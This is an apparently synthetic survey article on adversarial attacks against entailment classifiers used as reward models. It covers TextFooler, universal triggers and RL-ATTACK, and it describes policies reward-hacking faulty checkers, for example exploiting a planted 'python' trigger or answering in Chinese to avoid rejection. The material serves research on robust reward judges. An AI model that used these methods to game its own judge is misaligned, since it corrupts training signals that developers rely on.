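# Adversarial examples against entailment-based judges used as reward models

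## What entailment judges are and how their scores become rewards

An entailment judge is a model that decides whether one text supports or matches another. Researchers first built such models to test language understanding, and later used them to find statements in machine-written summaries and answers that the source documents did not support. Developers now also use the judge's verdicts to train language models. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes a text, the judge scores it, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. A judge used this way is a reward model, which is a learned model whose scores training tries to raise.

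Like other learned classifiers, entailment judges make mistakes, and some inputs reliably trigger them. An adversarial example is an input chosen so that a model misjudges it but a careful reader would not. Usually a person or a search program chooses the input. When the judge's score is used as a reward, training can also select such inputs, because any wrong text that scores well becomes more likely in the next round. This is one form of reward hacking, which *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes as optimising for what the checker accepts instead of for the intended task.

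### Premise, hypothesis and three labels

Entailment judges are based on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding which of three relations holds between two texts given in a fixed order, a premise and then a hypothesis. The relation is "entailment" if someone who reads the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" if the premise does not settle whether the hypothesis is true. The standard is an ordinary reader's judgment, which is looser than logical proof.

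*The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, from the Stanford NLP Group, contains 570,000 English sentence pairs labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. All five annotators agreed, for example, that "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". But for the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", three annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. The labels that classifiers learn from therefore contain some disagreement.

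A typical classifier reads the premise and hypothesis together and computes one raw score per label. It then exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the three, which turns them into probabilities. AdamCodd, in *DistilRoBERTa-NLI*, the documentation of a small open classifier, gives this worked pair:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is sleeping under the sun. | It's raining, and the cat is getting wet. | 1.3% | 8.2% | 90.5% |

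The verdict is contradiction, as a reader would expect. This classifier picks the right label on about 83% of its evaluation pairs.

Some judges have only two outputs, supported and unsupported. A consistency checker is a model of this kind trained to classify whether a source document supports a summary, sentence or claim. A general language model can be prompted to do the same task. When it is prompted to grade an answer, often against a reference answer, it is called a language-model judge. Cherif (2026) notes in *HalluScan* that language-model judges can catch subtler faults than simpler methods, but cost much more to run and may hallucinate themselves.

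### One direction or two

Entailment has a direction. "They are playing soccer" entails "they are playing a sport," but not the reverse. The two main uses of entailment judges differ in whether they check one direction or both.

The one-way test checks whether a source supports an output. In summarization, the source document is the premise, and the summary, or a single claim from it, is the hypothesis. The test only requires the source to entail the summary, because a good summary leaves out information. Requiring entailment in both directions would reject every summary that did so.

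The two-way test checks whether two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, treat two answers as equivalent when each entails the other, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" do. The word "Paris" alone asserts nothing, so the judge's input must also include the question. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" does entail the full sentence. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, supply this context by joining the question to each answer before their classifier compares them.

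Farquhar and colleagues used the test to sort many answers to one question into groups by meaning, a procedure known as semantic clustering. The algorithm takes each new answer and compares it, in both directions, with the first member of every existing cluster. If both directions hold, the answer joins that cluster; otherwise it starts a new one. The spread of answers over clusters then gives a measure of uncertainty, the semantic entropy:

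SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into cluster c, most simply estimated as the share of sampled answers in that cluster. The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and about 0.64 (with natural logarithms) if three answers split two to one. A high value suggests that the model is making its answers up, since their meaning changes from one sample to the next.

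The test can be too strict. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "in 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the algorithm put the answers in separate clusters and the model looked uncertain. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the difference probably did not matter for that question.

The same example shows why a judge that grades answers against a reference usually needs to check entailment in both directions. If it checks only that the reference entails the answer, a vague answer passes, since "in 1998" follows from the exact date. If it checks only that the answer entails the reference, an answer that states the right date and then adds a false claim passes, since it still entails the date.

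### Why developers use these judges

The older way to grade an answer automatically is to match it against a reference using fixed rules. This fails when a correct answer takes an unexpected form. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a physics question with the reference answer "4.9 J". A rule-based checker rejected "4.9 N·m", the same quantity in equivalent units, but a model trained to compare answers accepted it. The rule-based checker also rejected a correct equation of a line because the answer listed the three coordinates without "x =", "y =" and "z =" before them.

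Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, cites an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. On average, they accept between 86% and 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only between 35% and 58% on general science questions.

Summaries and long answers often have no reference to match. One alternative is to collect human ratings and train a reward model on them, but this is expensive and each new task needs its own ratings. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, avoided both problems by using an existing entailment classifier. Its output depends only on the source and the summary, so they could train on documents without reference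 summaries.

Cost also matters because training calls the judge so often. For example, a training run with 10,000 questions, eight answers to each and five sentences per answer would need 400,000 verdicts. Ma and colleagues considered large commercial models too expensive for this and trained a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters instead. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) gives the same reason for the growing use of small encoder models (networks that score text but don't write it) as rewards.

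### From a verdict to a reward

The most direct reward is the logarithm of the entailment probability:

r = log P(entailment | source, output)

Roit and colleagues used this form in an early experiment on news summaries. The policy receives the whole reward at the end-of-text marker, because the classifier is designed for complete sentences or summaries. The reward is zero when the judge gives entailment a probability of 100%, and it falls steeply as the probability approaches zero. The cat pair above would receive a reward of log 0.013, or about −4.3, while a probability of 90% would give about −0.1. Raising the probability from 1% to 10% therefore increases the reward far more than raising it from 90% to 99%.

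Long answers contain many claims, and one score for the whole text hides which of them failed. A common alternative has the judge check each sentence and rewards the share that pass. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, write it as

R = (1/n) Σ 1[g(yₛ, P) ≥ κ]

where n is the number of sentences, g(yₛ, P) is the judge's probability that the retrieved passages P support sentence yₛ, and κ is a threshold. The bracket counts as 1 when the sentence reaches the threshold and as 0 when it does not. An answer with three supported sentences out of four scores 0.75. The threshold discards the judge's degree of confidence, so a sentence that barely passes earns as much as one that passes with near certainty.

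Both formulas ignore the difference between neutral and contradiction, but *Self-Correcting RAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps it. The method multiplies each of the three probabilities by its own weight, with a large negative weight on contradiction, and adds the results. With illustrative weights of 1, 0 and −2, the cat pair would score 0.013 − 1.81, or about −1.8. Each sentence keeps its best score over several pieces of evidence, and the reward is the average over sentences. A sentence can therefore contradict one document and still score well if another document supports it. The paper uses this reward to guide a search among possible answers when a user asks a question, not to train the model, but the formula could also be used for training.

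Developers also mix entailment with other measures. A current example is RCPA, a training method for models that read both images and text, which Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, tested on image captions, geometry problems and chest X-ray reports. It compares an output with a reference answer in three ways:

- Semantic similarity, Sₛ: how close the two texts lie when a sentence-embedding model turns each into a list of numbers.
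- Factual consistency, S_f: an NLI model checks for entailment and contradiction in both directions.
- Entity overlap, Sₑ: how well the names and other entities in the two texts agree, measured by an F1 score, which penalises both missing and extra entities.

The total is

S = α·Sₛ + (1 − α)·[β·S_f + (1 − β)·Sₑ]

With the chosen values α = 0.6 and β = 0.7, similarity has a weight of 0.60, entailment 0.28 and entity overlap 0.12. The policy receives +1 if S exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise, and the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8 during training.

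These weights limit the entailment judge's influence. If each part runs from 0 to 1, an output with perfect similarity and perfect entity overlap reaches 0.72 even if its entailment score is 0, which clears the early threshold. To reach the final threshold of 0.8, it needs an entailment score of only about 0.29. This matters for sentences such as "there is a fracture" and "there is no fracture", which share nearly all their words and entities but have opposite meanings. Real embedding scores for such pairs would fall somewhat short of 1, so these figures are an upper limit on the problem, not an estimate of how often it happens.

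### How training uses the reward

Many of the systems in this field use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G answers and the judge scores all of them. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer, which measures how much better or worse it scored than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

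Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's rewards vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer normally receives the same advantage.

If four answers have rewards of 1.0, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Rewards of 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A quirk in the judge that raises one answer's reward by 0.01 can therefore affect the policy as much as a real difference in quality. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division.

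If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The RCPA experiments on image captions show how much this can matter. Training with the composite reward alone left BLEU-1, a measure of word overlap with the reference, at 0.444, compared with 0.446 before training. The score reached 0.748 only when the method also supplied the beginning of the correct answer in early training and gradually withdrew it. Yan and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to a shortage of positive rewards, since a model that knows little about a subject rarely writes an answer that passes.

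Most training also includes a KL penalty, a term that charges the policy for moving away from its starting distribution. The name refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to output y for prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under the starting model, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours outputs that the starting model found unlikely. In full, GRPO maximises

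average over tokens of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·D_KL

The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. Clipping limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy. The setting β, which is separate from the β in RCPA's reward, controls how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the starting model. Pham and colleagues set it to 0.04.

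Roit and colleagues, who used a different training algorithm, put the penalty into the reward itself:

r_total = (1 − α)·r + α·log(π_ref / π)

They tried values of 0.1 and 0.2 for α. In both cases, the penalty is meant to keep the policy from losing its ability to write normal text as training raises its score. A later section covers how well the penalty limits exploits.

### False acceptances and false rejections

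A judge's errors are either false rejections, which deny reward to good outputs, or false acceptances, which reward outputs that are wrong, unsupported or empty. Both distort the result when people use the judge only to measure quality, but they have different effects in training because the policy responds to them.

False rejections mostly remove useful signal. When a correct answer earns no reward, the training algorithm treats it the same as a wrong one, so learning takes longer. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, fixing a rule-based checker's false rejections raised the trained model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5, so the false rejections had weakened training but not made it fail.

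When the judge falsely accepts an output, the policy can learn to repeat it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) stresses that the policy can find these errors without access to the judge's code or weights. It only needs to sample outputs and receive rewards, since training makes rewarded outputs more likely. GRPO has no separate way to check whether a reward was deserved.

How often a judge errs is a poor guide to the damage. Suppose first that errors strike at random. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct outputs that it rejects. On average, a correct output then earns more than a wrong one by

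J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With false acceptances at 20% and false rejections at 10%, J is 0.7, so the useful signal shrinks by 30% but still favors correct answers. Policies can often learn despite a lot of such noise. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But tolerance varies, and a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

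Errors that follow a pattern are different, because a policy can learn the pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by planting specific errors in a checker for simple arithmetic tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the policy solved 85.6% of problems on the first attempt after training with a clean checker, but 0.6% after training with one that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", performance stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the policy produced the trigger at the start and how much extra reward the trigger brought.

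This contrast has exceptions. A policy can also learn to avoid false rejections. When a checker rejected answers in English, one policy began answering in Chinese. Some false acceptances do little harm because the policy never learns to exploit them. In another study, faulty software tests inflated the training reward by about eight points, but accuracy on new problems stayed the same.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a stricter definition of reward hacking, under which judge errors alone are not enough. The judge's acceptance rate must rise between two points in training while true correctness falls. If the judge accepts a share p of outputs and a share q of those are wrong, correctness is p(1 − q). Suppose acceptance rises from 40% to 80% while the wrong share of accepted outputs grows from 10% to 60%. The reward doubles, but correctness falls from 36% to 32%. In the paper's simulations,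 a policy that began with half of its accepted outputs wrong showed this pattern throughout the recorded run. When one in ten was wrong at the start, acceptance and correctness rose together.

Replacing string matching with a learned judge changes the balance between the two errors. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to a standard set of mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some reward models have the opposite problem and reject far more answers than they should. The effect on training depends largely on whether the wrong answers a judge accepts share a feature that a policy could learn to produce.

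## Small edits that flip an entailment classifier

The simplest way to look for adversarial examples is to change a word or two in a premise-hypothesis pair that the classifier labels correctly. Researchers have automated this search by swapping in synonyms, by adding one fixed word to every hypothesis, and by training a second model to choose the edits. Each method can cut a classifier's accuracy on some standard test pairs from about 90% to a few per cent.

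A policy benefits when the judge wrongly accepts its output, but most of the successful attacks in this literature push the classifier away from "entailment". Low accuracy therefore does not by itself give a policy anything to exploit.

### Replacing the words that matter most

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a synonym attack that later papers still use for comparison. It does not need the classifier's weights, only the label probabilities that the classifier returns for each edited text. The attack works as follows:

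1. Delete each word of the hypothesis in turn and measure how much the probability of the correct label falls. Rank the words by this drop, ignoring common function words such as "the".
2. Take the highest-ranked word and collect up to 50 near-synonyms, using word vectors that place words of similar meaning close together. Keep only those with the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the sentence. Discard it if a sentence-embedding model, or sentence encoder, finds the new sentence too far from the old one.
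4. Submit the remaining versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the verdict, keep the one closest in meaning to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the correct label's probability most, and move on to the next word.

The score in the first step is

I(w) = F(Y | X) − F(Y | X without w)

where F(Y | X) is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label Y for text X. When deleting the word is enough to change the verdict, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability.

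In one successful attack, the premise described a child with wet hair holding a beach ball. Changing the hypothesis from "The child is at the beach" to "The youngster is at the shore" changed the classifier's verdict. Across 1,000 SNLI pairs, TextFooler lowered the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained text encoder, from 89.4% to 4.0%. It changed 18.5% of the words, or one or two in a typical eight-word hypothesis, and queried the classifier about 60 times per pair. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset drawn from speech, fiction and government reports, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 9.6%.

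Most of the attack's effect comes from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words instead, BERT still classified 59.2% of the SNLI pairs correctly. The verdict therefore depends heavily on a few words. Misinformation classifiers have a similar weakness. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that most successful attacks changed a single word.

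The similarity check in the third step has almost no effect on SNLI. Without it, accuracy after the attack is 3.6% instead of 4.0%, and the average similarity between original and edited sentences is 0.44 instead of 0.45. Jin and colleagues explain that the encoder is not very sensitive to changes in meaning in such short sentences. The attack can therefore accept some edits that a careful reader would reject.

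### One word in front of every hypothesis

TextFooler has to search again for each pair. A universal trigger is a fixed word or phrase that changes the verdict on almost any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for the trigger t that minimises

average over pairs x of L(ỹ, f(t; x))

where f(t; x) is the classifier's output when t stands in front of the hypothesis, ỹ is the label that the attacker wants, and L is a loss that shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in ỹ.

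Testing the whole vocabulary on thousands of pairs would be slow, so the search uses the classifier's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input would change the loss fastest. It begins by putting "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch and computing the average gradient at that word. For each word w in the vocabulary, it then estimates how much the loss would change if w replaced the current trigger:

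estimated change = (e_w − e_t) · ∇L

Here e_w and e_t are the vectors that represent the two words inside the classifier, and ∇L is the average gradient. The estimate is linear, so it is accurate only for small changes. The search therefore tests the 40 most promising words on real pairs and keeps the best. It repeats these steps until the trigger stops changing.

This gradient search needs the classifier's weights, but a random search works almost as well without them. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) also sampled words at random and kept those that raised the loss most. This random search found "sisters", which cut accuracy on entailed SNLI pairs from 91.0% to 0.6%, compared with 0.1% for "mars", the word found by the gradient search.

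The damage depends strongly on the correct label. In the table, the first column of results is for ESIM, a recurrent network that Wallace and colleagues attacked, and the second is for the classifier in the 2026 study. The third is for ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained encoder that Verma and Agarwal (2024) tested in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*.

| Correct label | ESIM, 2019 | Classifier in the 2026 study | ELECTRA-small, 2024 |
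|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% → 0.03% ("nobody") | 91.0% → 0.1% ("mars") | 90.2% → 25.8% |
| Neutral | 84.6% → 0.5% ("nobody") | 88.1% → 1.4% ("mars") | 86.7% → 25.8% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% → 73.3% ("joyously") | 79.5% → 59.5% ("joyously") | 91.1% → 83.6% |

ELECTRA-small did better than the other two models on entailed and neutral pairs, but not necessarily because it is stronger. Verma and Agarwal found their triggers on ESIM and applied them to ELECTRA-small, so some of the difference may reflect imperfect transfer. They also used a mixture of triggers instead of the single most damaging one. Random words did much less harm, lowering accuracy on entailed pairs to 71.2% and hardly affecting contradictions.

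Verma and Agarwal think contradictions are hard to flip because their hypotheses usually already contain words that classifiers associate with contradiction, and adding one word at the front seldom outweighs them. The next section covers this dataset shortcut.

### An attacker trained on the classifier's confidence

TextFooler and the trigger search follow fixed rules. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to choose the edits, using the classifier's output as the reward. The attacker is a BERT model, and training changes only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. For each position in the text, it gives a probability to every token that could go there.

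During training, the attacker replaces tokens at randomly chosen positions with samples from these probabilities. The general reward is

r = α·[C(y | x) − C(y | x′)] + (1 − α)·sim(x, x′)

where x is the original pair, x′ is the edited one, C(y | x) is the classifier's probability for the correct label y, and sim measures how similar the two texts are according to a sentence encoder. For the entailment experiments Chen and colleagues set α to 1, which removes the similarity term. The attacker then earns exactly as much as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. If an edit lowers it from 0.92 to 0.30, the reward is 0.62.

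Training raises

(1/b) Σ r · log A(t* | x)

where b is the number of pairs in the batch, t* is a replacement token that the attacker sampled, and A(t* | x) is the probability that the attacker gave it. The sum runs over all the pairs and edited positions. Edits that fool the classifier become more likely, and edits that make it more confident in the right answer become less likely.

After training, the attacker chooses positions more carefully, removing each token in turn to find the three that most affect the correct label's probability. It proposes its 40 most likely replacements for each position, and the search tries them one at a time, keeping those that lower that probability most. The attack stops when the verdict changes or it reaches the query limit. In one example, BERT correctly labelled the hypothesis "Bin Ladin's agenda stood out among those people." as "entailment" with 92%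 confidence. Replacing the full stop with the letter "g", which turned the last word into "peopleg", changed the label to "neutral" with 58% confidence.

The table gives BERT's accuracy after each attack, with the average number of queries per pair in brackets. The two MNLI columns cover MultiNLI's two test sets, one from the same genres as the training data and one from other genres.

| Attack | SNLI | MNLI, same genres | MNLI, other genres |
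|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.03% (13) | 0.90% (15) | 0.80% (16) |
| Same attacker without training | 5.73% (18) | 3.00% (14) | 2.10% (32) |
| TextFooler | 4.00% (60) | 9.60% (78) | 8.30% (86) |

RL-ATTACK changed only 3% to 5% of the tokens on average. The untrained attacker was already very effective, so most of the drop in accuracy comes from BERT's proposals and the search around them. Training the attacker removed more than half of the remaining accuracy. Other attacks in the comparison used only the verdict, not the probabilities, and lowered accuracy on SNLI to 1.3% with budgets of 1,000 queries per pair. Hiding the judge's probabilities would therefore slow an attack but not prevent it.

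RL-ATTACK's training loop has the same form as one that rewards a policy with a judge's score. In both, a model samples text, a classifier scores it, and training raises the log-probability of the sampled tokens in proportion to the score. GRPO uses each answer's advantage over its group as the weight, while RL-ATTACK uses the fall in the classifier's confidence. The confidence before the edit, C(y | x), is the same for every edit, so subtracting it does not change the expected gradient. The attacker would become an ordinary policy if its reward were the probability of entailment and it wrote the whole hypothesis.

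The attacker still differs from a policy in important ways. It starts from someone else's sentence and can change three tokens, whereas a policy controls the entire output. In training, the attacker could also edit the premise, which a policy normally cannot do. The attacker's reward does not discourage nonsense such as "peopleg", but a KL penalty would strongly discourage a policy from producing a string to which its starting model assigns such low probability. The penalty would discourage replacing one ordinary word with another much less.

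### Which label the flipped pairs receive

Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the classifier gives any wrong label, and they do not report which one. This matters because their reward treats the two wrong labels alike. A classifier earlier labelled the hypothesis that the cat is getting wet "contradiction" at 90.5%. Suppose an edit changed its scores to 40% contradiction, 50% neutral and 10% entailment. The attacker would earn a reward of about 0.5, and the attack would count as a success. A policy whose judge requires entailment to pass a threshold would earn nothing. If the reward were log P(entailment), however, the policy's score would rise from about −4.3 to −2.3, so a policy trained on that reward can benefit from a small gain in entailment probability even if the verdict never becomes "entailment".

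For universal triggers, two of the studies do report which labels the pairs received. The table shows that the most damaging triggers make false entailment verdicts rarer. The Decomposable Attention model is another classifier that Wallace and colleagues attacked.

| Classifier | Correct label | "Entailment" verdicts, no trigger | "Entailment" verdicts, with triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | Neutral | 11.7% | 0.01% to 0.4% |
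| Decomposable Attention | Contradiction | 5.1% | 0.03% to 2.9% |
| ELECTRA-small | Neutral | 7.3% | 0.6% |
| ELECTRA-small | Contradiction | 1.3% | 0.6% |

The first row corrects an apparent error in the published figures. The entailment and neutral columns seem to be swapped for neutral pairs, since the numbers under "entailment" match the accuracy the paper reports for those pairs elsewhere.

Most of the neutral pairs moved to "contradiction" instead. The Decomposable Attention model gave that label to 91.5% of them when "nobody" was added to the front, and ELECTRA-small did so for 73.6% with its mixture of triggers. Entailed pairs moved to the label associated with the trigger. Adding "nobody" moved 99.4% of them to "contradiction" and adding "championship" moved 98.4% to "neutral", so a policy that added these words to its answers would lose reward.

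Wallace and colleagues also searched for triggers that would produce "entailment", but these largely failed on both neutral and contradictory pairs. Arockiaraj and colleagues had a similar result for contradictions. Their best trigger for turning contradictions into entailments, "amusing", lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 66.1%, and random search found one nearly as effective, "talents", which lowered it to 66.7%. The study reports only accuracy, so the classifier may have labeled some or all of the newly misclassified pairs "neutral".

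The search for a trigger that would turn neutral pairs into entailments found "mars", which cut accuracy on neutral pairs to 1.4%. Those pairs probably became contradictions instead, because "mars" also cut accuracy on entailed pairs to 0.1%. A word that stops the classifier from recognizing nearly every entailed pair is unlikely to make it label neutral pairs as entailments.

Wallace and colleagues suspect that triggers fail in this direction because classifiers tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats many of the premise's words. A fixed trigger cannot repeat the words of every premise. The meaning of entailment is another reason, since adding a word to a hypothesis usually adds a detail, and the premise must support every detail.

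These limits apply to fixed words, not to edits chosen for one pair. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) tested such edits by replacing words in the hypothesis with synonyms to try to turn entailment into contradiction, or the reverse. A genetic algorithm creates 60 edited versions of a hypothesis and scores each by the probability the classifier gives the target label. High-scoring versions are more likely to become parents of the next generation, which mixes their words and adds new synonyms. The search runs for up to 20 generations and may change at most a quarter of the words.

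The attack by Alzantot and colleagues succeeded on 70% of 500 SNLI pairs that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one case, replacing "runner" with "racer" changed the verdict from entailment, at 86% confidence, to contradiction, at 43%. The paper does not give separate success rates for flips from entailment to contradiction and the reverse. If half the pairs began as contradictions, though, at least 40% of those must have received a false entailment verdict, because complete success on the other half would account for only 50 of the 70 percentage points.

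The classifier was a simple one that added up the word vectors in each sentence, and it was 83% accurate before the attack. We can't tell from this result how often the attack would produce false entailments in a current judge, but it does show that the failure of universal triggers doesn't make a classifier safe from other attacks. Like this attacker, a policy can fit its words to each source, because it reads the source before writing about it.

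### Whether the new verdict is actually wrong

An edit can change the correct answer as well as the verdict, in which case the classifier has made no mistake. Negative words are the clearest example. In one attack by Verma and Agarwal, the premise describes a woman buying food from a street vendor, and the edited hypothesis reads "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside." The sentence is ungrammatical, but a reader could reasonably take it as a denial, which would make "contradiction" a fair verdict.

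In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) attacked a RoBERTa-based fact checker that decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or gives too little information. An ordinary trigger search produced 18 leading triggers, 8 of which were negations such as "nothing", "nobody" and "neither", which can change a claim's meaning. The researchers then added a term to the search that favoured triggers that kept the claim's meaning, as judged by a separate sentence-similarity model. With this term, only 1 of the 18 leading triggers was a negation.

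The table gives the fact checker's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged over the ten best triggers for each direction.

| Correct label → target label | No trigger | Ordinary trigger | Trigger that should keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported → refuted | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |
| Refuted → supported | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| Not enough information → supported | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.821 |

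Most of the drop on supported claims disappeared when the trigger had to preserve the meaning. Changes in meaning therefore explain much of the apparent damage, but not all of it, since 0.702 is still well below 0.938. Neither kind of trigger did much to increase false "supported" verdicts, the errors that would matter most for a reward.

The remaining weakness also appears with coherent text. Atanasova and colleagues also had GPT-2, an early language model, write complete claims containing the meaning-preserving triggers. Human annotators found these claims highly coherent, but the fact checker's F1 score fell from 0.866 on the original claims to 0.635 on the generated ones.

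Synonym attacks raise the same problem in a milder form. Human judges gave the original and edited sentences the same label for 85% of the SNLI examples that Jin and colleagues checked. Some of the remaining 15% may reflect ordinary disagreement about entailment, but in others the edit changed the correct label. For example, the premise "a kid in a red hat is running" entails "a kid is running". After TextFooler replaces "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis, the correct label becomes neutral. A classifier that switches from "entailment" to "neutral" is correct, but the switch still counts toward the attack's success rate.

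Other human tests suggest that this is common. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people judged the sentiment of original and edited texts. They chose the correct label for 88.8% of the originals but only 71.9% of the edited ones. Two of the nine attacks left people at or barely above chance. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), raters tended to disagree that the substituted words preserved the meaning for every attack tested, including TextFooler. Neither study covered entailment, where small changes of meaning matter even more than for sentiment. An entailment can depend on any word, whereas a negative review is still negative if "youngsters" replaces "kids".

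RL-ATTACK has had no comparable human check. By sentence-encoder similarity, its edited hypotheses are closer to the originals than TextFooler's (0.65 to 0.73, versus 0.45 to 0.58), and a typo such as "peopleg" clearly doesn't change the meaning. But the attacker's reward did not include similarity, and replacing three tokens can change the meaning of a short sentence. RL-ATTACK's accuracy figures may therefore count some correct verdicts as errors.

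One solution is to work out the new label along with the edit. *NatLogAttack* (2023) does this with natural logic, a system of rules for how replacing a word with a broader, narrower or opposite one affects what a sentence entails. These rules give the correct label after each edit, so the method can make both edits that preserve the label and edits meant to change it. It does not turn neutral pairs into entailments or contradictions, because sentences can be neutral towards each other in too many ways for the new label to be reliable.

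Checking the label is especially important when the target is "entailment". Replacing "girl" with "kid" in an unsupported summary can make it true. A policy that learned such edits would improve its output, so the higher reward would be correct.

### What retraining recovers

The usual fix is adversarial retraining, in which developers add correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. It works well against a known list of triggers. Verma and Agarwal continued training ELECTRA-small on 6,000 SNLI pairs, half of them with triggers in front of the hypothesis. Accuracy on triggered entailments rose from 25.8% to 90.1%, and on triggered neutral pairs from 25.8% to 87.5%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, by 1.3 points for entailments and 1.9 for neutral pairs. The test used triggers of the same kind as the retraining data, so it does not show how accurate the classifier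 would be on triggers found by a new search.

Adversarial training helps much less when attackers search for new examples against the retrained model. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT from scratch with TextFooler's examples added, then ran TextFooler on the new classifier. Its accuracy under attack rose only from 4.0% to 8.3%, and the attack had to change 20.1% of the words instead of 18.5%. When Alzantot and colleagues retrained a sentiment classifier with adversarial examples added to its training set, it labelled almost all of those examples correctly, but new ones fooled it as easily as before.

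Repeated rounds of retraining can help more. Arockiaraj and colleagues alternated between finding new triggers for a sentiment classifier and retraining it on them. After 100 rounds, accuracy on attacked reviews had risen from 3.0% to 48.8%. They did not try this on entailment.

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *VAULT*, used a language model to write new adversarial examples instead of editing old ones. Their method has a repeating cycle:

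1. For each premise, retrieve similar SNLI examples with all three labels.
2. Show these to a language model and ask it to write a hypothesis with a chosen label.
3. Keep the hypothesis only if the classifier gets it wrong.
4. Ask three other language models to label the pair, and keep it only if all three agree with the chosen label.
5. Add the surviving pairs to the training data, retrain the classifier, and start again.

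The filters are strict. Each of the two basic retrieval methods produced about 30,000 candidates, of which roughly 6,000 to 6,600 survived. With the best settings, the accuracy of a RoBERTa classifier changed as follows:

| Test set | Before VAULT | After VAULT |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 88.5% | 92.6% |
| Adversarial NLI | 75.0% | 81.0% |
| MultiNLI | 54.7% | 72.0% |

Adversarial NLI consists of examples that people wrote to fool earlier classifiers. The six-point gain there shows that VAULT corrected some real weaknesses, and the larger gain on MultiNLI suggests that it also helped the classifier with unfamiliar kinds of text. By comparison, adding about 685,000 synthetic examples that did not target the classifier's errors raised MultiNLI accuracy only to 57.6%.

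Kazoom and colleagues did not attack the retrained classifier with synonyms, triggers or a trained attacker. TextFooler cut a BERT model's accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 4.0%, so a four-point gain on unedited SNLI pairs is little evidence of how the retrained classifier would perform under such an attack. The results also combine all three labels, so they don't show whether VAULT reduced false entailments or mainly corrected other errors. Only language models check the new labels, so any mistake shared by all three models enters the training data as a correct answer.

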